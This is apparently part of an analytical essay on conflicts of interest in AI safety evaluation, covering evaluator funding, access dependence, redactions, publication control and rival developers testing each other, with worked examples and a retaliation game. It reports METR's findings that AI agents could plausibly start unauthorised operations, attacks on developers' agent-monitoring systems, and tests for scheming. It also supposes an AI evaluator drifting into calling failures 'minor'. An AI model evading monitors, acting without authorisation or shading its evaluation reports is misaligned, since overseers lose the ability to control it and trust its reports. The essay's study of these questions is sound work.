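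The experiment paid 108 experts to review the files. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the offender as riskier than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The typical difference was smaller, and not every expert showed a bias.

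The experiment compared two sides, so it measured the gap between them but not how far either had moved from a neutral score. It also can't separate the effect of payment from other influences. An expert paid by one side also talks to its lawyer and may come to feel part of a team. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes this feeling as a possible cause of bias, alongside a tendency to overlook contrary evidence.

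An AI developer's wishes are also more complicated than a prosecutor's. The developer may want to hear about all the flaws privately so it can fix them, but still prefer a mild public report. A contractor that wants to please such a developer would tell it frankly about the flaws and be more lenient in the public report.

### Moral seduction and deliberate shading

Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores so they could see how they compared. Even then, experts typically thought that people in jobs unlike their own were most vulnerable to bias, Murrie said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

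Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call the process behind such blindness "moral seduction". They argue that most professionals who slant their conclusions do so unintentionally. Pressure builds gradually, and people who want a certain answer notice the evidence for it and look harder for faults in the evidence against it. They then feel the evidence has led them to their conclusion.

The theory also explains how small concessions could grow. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. In the second, the client goes a little further, and an auditor who objected would have to explain why the earlier version was acceptable. By the third year, the auditor may approve a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth, the two are hiding it together. An AI evaluator that tests each new version of a model could follow the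 same path if it once agreed to call a type of failure "minor".

Private answers should help distinguish deliberate shading to keep a client from moral seduction, in which the evaluator's judgement itself has shifted. An evaluator who shades findings on purpose knows the honest answer and could give it in private, especially if offered money for it, while one whose judgement has shifted would still give the biased answer.

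Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with 112 volunteers in groups of four. Two people negotiated the sale of a company, and each had an agent who advised on its value. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors.

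Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the valuations that the agents' own clients had announced. Agents knew their role had some influence on their valuations but greatly underestimated it. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

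The researchers also varied how the agents were paid. Some got a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some a small fee plus whatever "future business" the client chose to award. The payment scheme made no clear difference to the private valuations. But with only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a follow-up, every agent received a flat fee, and the two sides' valuations still differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

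These agents were mostly young people recruited near two universities, and $3 is a weak reward for accuracy. The same paper reports an experiment with 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, who read five difficult cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them accepted its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. No real client or fee was involved, so imagining a client was enough to shift their judgement a little.

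The false readings in Gujarat look more like deliberate shading, or at least deliberate corner-cutting. An auditor who invents a reading knows nobody took it, and the same firms reported differently when checks and pay were different. Moral seduction fits the valuation experiments better, because agents stayed biased even when honesty paid. The forensic experiment fits either explanation, since the experts gave their scores only to the side they thought had hired them, and some may have known they were helping it.

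A red-team evaluator can knowingly misreport its work or interpret its results leniently in good faith. Repeat checks would expose an evaluator that claimed to have run tests it skipped, but the threat of punishment would do little to correct one that believes its own lenient interpretation.

People accept someone else's slanted proposal more readily than they make one themselves, according to research that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite. Evaluators may therefore also be more prone to bias when they review a developer's tests than when they run their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained the model further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results because few of them had the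 equipment to repeat the work.

The assessors did push back, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. The experiment with professional auditors is also somewhat reassuring. Half worked out their own answer before seeing the company's accounts and half saw the accounts first, but the order made no significant difference.

### What developers pay evaluators

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture combines several of these interests. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team working inside Anthropic. The team is to red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

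Accenture had moved into the field shortly before, when it agreed in January 2026 to acquire Faculty, a British company with about 400 staff that had worked closely with the UK government (Bloomberg, *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push*, 2026). Faculty's chief executive was to become Accenture's chief technology officer.

Accenture also earns money from Claude in other ways. Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and a dedicated business group would help companies adopt it. Stanciuc reported that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Faculty could therefore hurt its parent company's sales, as well as its own chance of another contract, by finding a serious flaw in Claude.

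Accountants have argued about a similar arrangement for decades. By 1999, the largest US accounting firms got 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, and they sold much of that work to companies they audited. Some studies found that large consulting fees biased the audits and others did not, so Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call the conclusion controversial. They also have only indirect evidence that companies' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason to avoid writing one but does not show how often they do.

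A firm as large as Accenture may still give in to pressure from a single client. Research on whether large audit firms are more independent has been inconclusive, and the career of the partner in charge of an account can depend on that client even when the firm does not. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had an internal group to uphold its standards, but the firm's leaders overruled that group on the accounts of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding its losses.

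Accenture also has some reason to be strict. Its customers would blame it if Claude failed in their businesses, and Anthropic says Accenture will use its knowledge of how companies use AI. This gives Faculty a motive to look for flaws that would harm corporate customers, but a weaker motive to look for dangers that fall mainly on other people, such as Claude helping someone make a biological weapon.

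Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way to fund them. According to Stanciuc, the pooled or government funding Anthropic would prefer does not exist yet.

Evidence from Gujarat gives some support for pooled funding, but only in combination with other safeguards. A central fund paid the auditors there, who also had no say over which plants they audited and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. If Anthropic paid into a pool but chose its own evaluator, the evaluator would still have reason to keep Anthropic happy. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed that Anthropic also keeps a right to approve reports from evaluators that are new to it.

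Under its published terms, OpenAI offers all outside assessors payment, as money, free use of its models or both, and says that no payment ever depends on the results. This sets the extra fee in the earlier sum to zero. Assessors can still hope for repeat business, though, since OpenAI decides whom to invite next time.

Concern about secrecy could strengthen that hope. Developers fear that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and one proposal under discussion would ban reviewers from working at two laboratories at once, according to Stan. If the ban applied to whole firms, each evaluation firm could work for only one laboratory at a time and would have more to lose by offending it.

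Some assessors decline OpenAI's money on principle. OpenAI does not name them, but METR's $71 million in commitments shows that an evaluator can raise large sums elsewhere. An evaluator that refuses fees has no profit to gain from the next contract, but it still needs the developer's permission to test and may rely on free use of the models to run enough tests.

None of the experiments described here measured the effect of payment on AI red teaming. They come from pollution control, accounting, forensic psychology and a laboratory negotiation, while the evidence from AI consists of contracts, announcements and press reports. It is reasonable to expect some bias in paid red teaming, because the experiments found effects among professionals in quite different jobs. But we can't estimate the size of that bias from the 29% of readings that auditors in Gujarat falsely reported as within the limit,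 because AI evaluators have different fees, checks and reputations.

### Shared donors and former colleagues

An evaluator that refuses developers' money has to find another funder. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined who funds and staffs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. The Forum had published an open letter asking leading AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman doubts that many of the Forum's members meet that description.

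Many of them, Bak-Coleman writes, belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Its donors have given heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman cites a paper on the website of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy for this claim. The blog post adds a map of the connections, which Bak-Coleman made with extensive help from AI and describes as incomplete. The map shows billionaires investing in AI companies and also funding charities, which create organisations that call themselves independent evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

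Bak-Coleman gives two examples of staff ties. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism.

Dattani's roles connect two evaluators. This might make them less likely to criticise each other's work, but it gives neither a stake in a developer. Hedley's past job at OpenAI has different effects from the hope of a future one. A former employee may still own shares or have friends at the company, and may also know where to look for its weaknesses. As with the grant reviewers that Li studied, a connection could bring both bias and useful knowledge.

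Hope of a future job is harder to see because it leaves no record until somebody changes employer. It can also persist under a rule against fees, since testers at an organisation that takes no money from developers may still hope to work for one. In accounting, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, auditors go to work for their clients far more often than the reverse, and they argue that such moves give the two sides a common identity. The direction of the bias is less certain in red teaming, because a tester who wants a job may avoid annoying the company or may try to impress it by finding a spectacular flaw.

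Bak-Coleman expects two replies from defenders of the evaluators. The first is that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, so they no longer profit personally. This is only a partial answer, because a charity that keeps shares in a developer has more to give away when the developer does well, and an evaluator that depends on its grants could benefit too. That interest disappears only if the charity sells the shares. The second reply is that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds about the companies. A sale would remove a direct financial stake but would not end old friendships.

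Bak-Coleman responds that individual intentions are irrelevant because the public has to be able to trust the whole structure. He asks how readers would feel if oil companies' investors funded the charities behind an environmental inspector, and draws similar comparisons with tobacco and with drug companies, whose sponsorship of trials has been studied separately. These comparisons make a good case that the ties could damage trust, but they don't show that the ties have changed any findings. Bak-Coleman does not identify a report that an evaluator softened for a donor's sake.

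Under METR's written conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, METR should record the full details of any conflicts among staff who work on a risk assessment, and how those staff contributed. It should then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test closely resembles the American rule for auditors. The quoted passage covers these staff, and Bak-Coleman extends it to METR's donors. Conflicts among staff are easier to manage because METR can reassign the work, whereas everyone on its payroll depends on its donors.

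The same donors could also push evaluators to exaggerate. Donors who give because they fear an AI catastrophe may see less need for an evaluator that keeps finding models safe. An evaluator they fund might therefore overrate signs of dangerous ability, even while their investments gave it a reason to protect a developer. Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims", but the post's case against the evaluators is based on their closeness to the industry.

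The two pressures need not cancel out, because they can affect different findings. An evaluator might describe a model's hacking ability in alarming terms, which would please a worried donor and could make the product look impressive. The same evaluator might pay little attention to racial stereotypes or the treatment of data workers, topics that would embarrass the developer and interest that donor less. A reader who checked only whether the evaluator's reports sounded harsh or mild overall would miss this difference.

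METR could have announced only the most dramatic of its three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not. That is some evidence against simply calling METR alarmist, though it comes from only one report, which can't show which tests METR chose not to run. A better check would be to give the same transcripts to evaluators with different funders and compare how severely they rated each failure.

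## Dependence on access and permission to publish

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It is still subject to access dependence, which is an evaluator's need for a developer's consent to test the developer's next model, read its internal documents or question its staff. An older forum post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, lists the companies' willingness to give access as one of the factors that would determine how much auditing METR did.

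Lost access is harder to replace than lost money. If a donor leaves, another can step in, but nobody except Anthropic can let an evaluator study Anthropic's unreleased models. The sum that described a paid evaluator's temptation needs only small changes:

Gain from a mild report = (rise in the chance of further access × value of that access) − (chance of discovery × penalty)

Access can be valuable to an evaluator even without payment. It could give a non-profit evidence available nowhere else, or better standing with governments and donors because it has seen that evidence.

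Free use of a developer's models resembles both access and payment. METR uses a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge, in its evaluations, research and engineering. It does not count them as funding, although OpenAI's terms for outside assessors list free use of its models as a form of payment. A donor could at least remove this part of the dependence by paying for the tokens.

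A developer can also control what an evaluator publishes if their agreement lets the developer edit, redact or veto the report.

Some of this secrecy is legitimate. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An evaluator that followed such rules would leave material out of its reports even if it never wanted to work with the developer again. An omission therefore suggests access dependence only if the evaluator would have published the same material about a company whose access it didn't need.

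What an evaluator would have done is hard to observe, but a reader can ask whether it could have described the omitted material in general terms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic let its model Mythos 5 search internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft safety assessment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's review called the draft largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment when it could have included an abstracted version. Anthropic published the objection but kept the incident secret.

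### The pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an unusually frank account of how the need for access affected an evaluation. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI.

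METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve as a whole. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft, explicitly to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its reports for approval.

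METR considered this a clear improvement but said it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". Participants could leave silently, for any reason, until they approved the release of their non-public information. Four companies finished the pilot, but readers can't tell whether any others joined and then left.

Suppose five companies join an evaluation and the evaluator finds serious weaknesses at two of them. If one of those two leaves and the report doesn't mention it, the report covers four companies, one with a serious weakness. The rate falls from 40% to 25%, even though every sentence in the report is true. The possibility of a silent exit also gives companies some bargaining power, even if no company uses it, because the evaluator knows that a dispute could lead a participant to leave.

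The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark these redactions. METR said it also set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and gave this as an example of how its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions.

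METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships, so it may have applied a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones. Careful writers do drop weak and marginal claims, so an evaluator can have a good reason for each cut and still bias the report. If it has five favorable and five unfavorable observations about a company's safeguards, all shaky, and drops only the unfavorable ones, readers get a rosier picture.

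METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This may be fair, because companies that disclose different things are hard to compare. But it avoids singling out the company with the weakest safeguards, which a customer or regulator might have wanted to identify.

METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. It also says that, except in the places it marked, no company redacted anything important to those conclusions. By its own account, dependence on access affected the design of the exercise, the redactions it contested and some of the detail, but not what it concluded. METR found that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but lacked the means to make them very hard to shut down.

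METR knows better than anyone what it cut, but it may not judge its own leniency well. In the valuation experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, the agents greatly underestimated how much their role had shifted their estimates, and they would probably have stood by their conclusions too.

A reader commenting on METR's summary said that METR held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships, and concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. This goes a little further than METR's own explanation, which was that the claims were weak and marginal. Whether the evaluator needs the relationship more depends on what each side would lose if it ended.

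### How the terms changed during 2026

The terms between an evaluator and a developer can differ greatly within a few months, as they did in METR's later work on Anthropic's models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

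Anthropic provided more for the next model. By the time of a September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks for that model and other Anthropic models, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible. The developer chooses what to share, so it partly decides how confident an evaluator can be. A cautious or vague conclusion may look like leniency when the evaluator had too little information.

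The September work was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR's approval shows that it accepted the wording, but this is weaker evidence of its view than a text that nobody else could edit.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, but the reviewers say their conclusions did not change. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic began offering METR wider access, and expected different terms in future.

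Different terms applied to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

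| Work by METR | Anthropic's power over the text | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Supporting details removed; nothing important to the conclusions missing unless marked |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Review and edit | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Veto or redact any part | No redactions; no conclusions changed |
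| Assessment of research acceleration, November | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

Anthropic could veto METR's October review but redacted nothing from it. It made many redactions to the November assessment, where it could remove only non-public information. The likely reason is that METR had seen different amounts of secret material. The October review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on extensive private data. A statement that the developer redacted nothing may therefore mean only that the review contained little to redact. And if Anthropic had used its veto in October, there would have been no published review to disclose it.

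Redaction statements also follow different rules, so a reader has to know which rule applies before relying on one. In the spring pilot, an unmarked passage could still be missing details that METR considered less relevant, whereas in October "no redactions" covered the whole text. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a member of its staff, listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions. The list gave readers an idea of what was missing, but they still had to trust METR about its importance.

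In November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

This is a plausible reason. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post on the assessment, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including measurements from model training, the computing power spent on different kinds of training, and forecasts for a future model. Rivals would learn a lot from these. Someone worried about the speed of AI development could even argue for keeping them secret on safety grounds.

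The secrecy still keeps useful information from readers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. A competitor could use that analysis to plan its own research, and a government would need it to judge how soon the situation might become dangerous. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and he backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let legislators see the evidence without relying on an evaluator that needs the company's permission.

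METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. An evaluator's leniency can affect its conclusions most when the evidence is this ambiguous. METR's own staff could catch a lenient reading of clear evidence as a mistake, but when several readings are reasonable, an evaluator can in good faith choose the one most favorable to the developer, and nobody outside can check that choice if the evidence is secret.

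Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a similar argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra accepts that outsiders must generally trust an evaluator not to lie, but argues that they should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". Cotra also expected trade secrets to make full transparency impossible. By that standard, the November assessment gave outsiders METR's conclusion but only part of the information they would need to judge METR's work.

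### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest public disagreement between METR and Anthropic was over a threshold in Anthropic's policy on the risks of advanced models. The threshold serves as an early warning for automated research, and *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, quotes it as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic had recently changed this threshold, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains the change and the company's assessment of the risk.

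*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that assessment, which differed in tone. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

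METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it omitted how close that guess was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

If, for illustration, the best estimate were 1.97 and errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is at least 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower this chance, perhaps considerably, but someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" is unlikely to guess that the company thought the figure could plausibly have reached 2 already.

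METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Models should cross an early-warning threshold before they become seriously dangerous, so low risk is not evidence that they haven't crossed it.

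According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This does not settle whether Anthropic crossed its threshold in July, because METR used a different baseline from Anthropic's policy, which compares progress with the period before AI assistance. Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra, who thought on reading METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is stronger than METR's "plausible", but it is weak evidence that METR softened its official view, because Cotra was writing about November and METR's review was about July.

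METR could make this criticism because it relied on Anthropic for access. A fully independent outsider with only the public report could not have compared the two wordings. Anthropic also let METR publish the criticism. The published texts do not show whether an evaluator with nothing to lose would have used a harsher word, such as "misleading".

### Negotiations over who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication. Both people spoke anonymously because the talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot check their account directly.

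The companies worried most that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. Besides the proposed ban on working at two laboratories at once, the negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work. Monitoring could prevent leaks, but it might also make the evaluators more cautious about which documents they open and which staff they question, and it would give the company early notice of anything embarrassing.

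A third person, who knew about past dealings with the laboratories, told Reuters that the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. METR's November assessment, published three weeks later, fits this description well. Reuters also noted that the companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. Such a company has reason to worry about leaks to competitors and about bad news reaching investors, and a single redaction can address both concerns.

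On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic said that it wanted to be accountable to the public but could not release everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It would instead show the information to evaluators, who would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, and Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

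This arrangement gives evaluators freedom over their conclusions, which METR used in November, but less freedom over the evidence they can publish. The pledge to allow publication without editorial control is compatible with the right to redact, as long as "key findings" means only the verdict.

Anthropic also said that, to count as independent, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, apart from the free tokens it receives. The operational part is harder to meet, because the employee-like access that makes an embedded evaluator useful also makes its work depend on the company.

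OpenAI's public position was similar. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four assessors including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged the agreements narrower than Altman's pledge. He also pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, which bears on how easily a developer could stop.

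### Does the need for access soften reports?

The argument for bias is that evaluators need access, developers can withdraw it, and evaluators therefore soften their reports. But evaluators need developers to grant access only for some work. METR lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, dating from 2023 to September 2026, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three, which it produced with no company involvement, all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights, so an evaluator needs no permission to test them. For products sold over the internet, an evaluator can test the public version but cannot see internal models or unfiltered reasoning without the developer's help. To learn what happens inside a company, such as how its own staff use AI, an evaluator has almost no alternative to asking the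 company.

A developer can withdraw access, since most of these arrangements are voluntary. Public commitments make withdrawal somewhat harder. Amodei and Altman have made public promises, and the companies that signed the White House Accord in September pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But a company could keep that pledge and still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. Anthropic already works with Accenture and the outside evaluator SecureBio, and was in early discussions with several others. METR also works with several developers, so it would still have material if one of them dropped it. Reports that models were withheld from the UK's institute suggest that even a government body can fail to get access.

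No developer is publicly known to have dropped METR after a critical report, and Anthropic widened METR's access in October 2026 after METR had twice found problems in its work. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said that the argument overlooked a possible large speed-up before full automation.

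OpenAI seems to have been similarly tolerant. METR's president testified to the US Senate in September about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. In October, METR and Redwood published new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, according to METR's list. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR the following month.

The third step, that the evaluator softens its reports, is partly true by METR's own admission. Its relationships made it more willing to accept redactions and influenced what it left out of the spring report. The critical findings show that an evaluator that needs access can still publish unwelcome conclusions, but METR may criticise developers a little less often or less sharply than it otherwise would.

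The weight of each critical finding also depends on how unwelcome it was to the developer. A developer that wants secure monitoring benefits when a friendly tester finds holes in it, so such findings are weak evidence of METR's independence. METR's conclusion that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research looks bolder, but it suited the company's public message. Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern and called for the industry to slow down, as Brinsa notes. Inside access did make METR's view more alarming, since Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a large speed-up. The May review is better evidence of independence, because METR told readers that the company's reasoning was inadequate. The November judgement on the threshold is also better evidence, because it contradicted the company's published position.

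More examples of this kind would be evidence against evaluators deliberately and heavily softening their findings, but they could not show how many critical reports developers have kept from being published.

| | Developers block some reports | Developers block none |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments begun | 20 | 15 |
| Mild results | 10 | 10 |
| Harsh results | 10 | 5 |
| Harsh results blocked | 5 | 0 |
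| Published | 10 mild, 5 harsh | 10 mild, 5 harsh |

The public record is the same in both cases. All 15 published reports could truthfully state that the developer had changed no conclusions, and the evaluator's admirers could cite the five harsh ones as proof of its courage. But in the first case, half of the harsh results are missing from the record. Readers can't tell the two cases apart by counting the published criticisms or reading them more closely. They would need to know how many assessments were begun, and that number stays secret when the evaluator exits silently.

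In November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything from the report and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. That right addresses redactions in published reports, but not reports that a developer blocks or assessments that an evaluator never proposes because it expects a refusal.

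## Commercial rivals as evaluators

A rival evaluator is a company that tests a model while selling a competing one. A harsh report can win it business. For example, a bank choosing between two chatbots may buy the evaluator's after reading that the other leaks private data. A rival is therefore likely to exaggerate, looking harder for flaws and rating them as more serious than an evaluator with nothing to sell would.

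Rivals may also have reason to be lenient with each other. A company that publishes a damaging report on a competitor can expect one in return, and a scare about one chatbot may make customers and legislators wary of all of them. Two rivals might therefore each leave out their most damaging findings without agreeing to do so.

Shared investors may add to the leniency. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter. An investor in both companies gains little when customers move from one to the other, but loses on both investments if alarm about AI spreads.

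### When fear of retaliation wins

A simple game shows when a rival would keep quiet. Suppose company A finds a serious flaw in company B's model. Publishing it would bring A a one-time gain of $3 million in new business. B would then publish a harsh report on A in every later round of testing, and each report would cost A $1 million. If A keeps quiet, it gains and loses nothing.

A loss next year matters less to A than a loss today. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight that A gives to a loss one round ahead, between 0 and 1. A loss two rounds ahead has a weight of δ², and so on. The total cost of retaliation is:

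δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ ÷ (1 − δ)

A stays lenient if this cost exceeds 3, which happens when δ is above 0.75.

| Discount factor | Cost of retaliation | Gain from a harsh report | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Publish |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 | Stay lenient |

The discount factor, δ, also depends on how likely another round is. If A values next year's money at 95% of today's and sees a 70% chance of another round, δ is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, and A publishes. If that chance rises to 90%, δ is about 0.86 and A keeps quiet. In this game, a permanent testing programme gives the companies more reason to withhold findings about each other than a single exchange does, even though it sounds like a more serious commitment.

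If a harsh report also alarms the public and immediately lowers A's payoff by 1, A's net gain from publishing it falls to 2, and A stays lenient once δ exceeds two-thirds. If B instead stops retaliating after two rounds, retaliation can lower A's total payoff by at most 2, so A publishes the harsh report however patient A is.

Economists often use games like this to explain how selfish players can cooperate. Here the cooperation harms the people who rely on the reports. The threat of retaliation would deter A from inventing flaws as well as from reporting real ones. To deter only false claims, someone would have to be able to check what A reported, and A would have to suffer only when it was wrong.

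### What Anthropic and OpenAI found in each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company wrote the report on its competitor, and they published their findings at the same time (Techzine, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, 2025).

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore show how the models themselves behaved, and customers using the finished products might have seen fewer failures.

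OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, disguised harmful requests, factual errors and scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. Anthropic had Claude-based agents hold thousands of simulated conversations with each model, according to a summary of its work, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic also built fictional scenarios by hand and had an AI investigator examine each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each.

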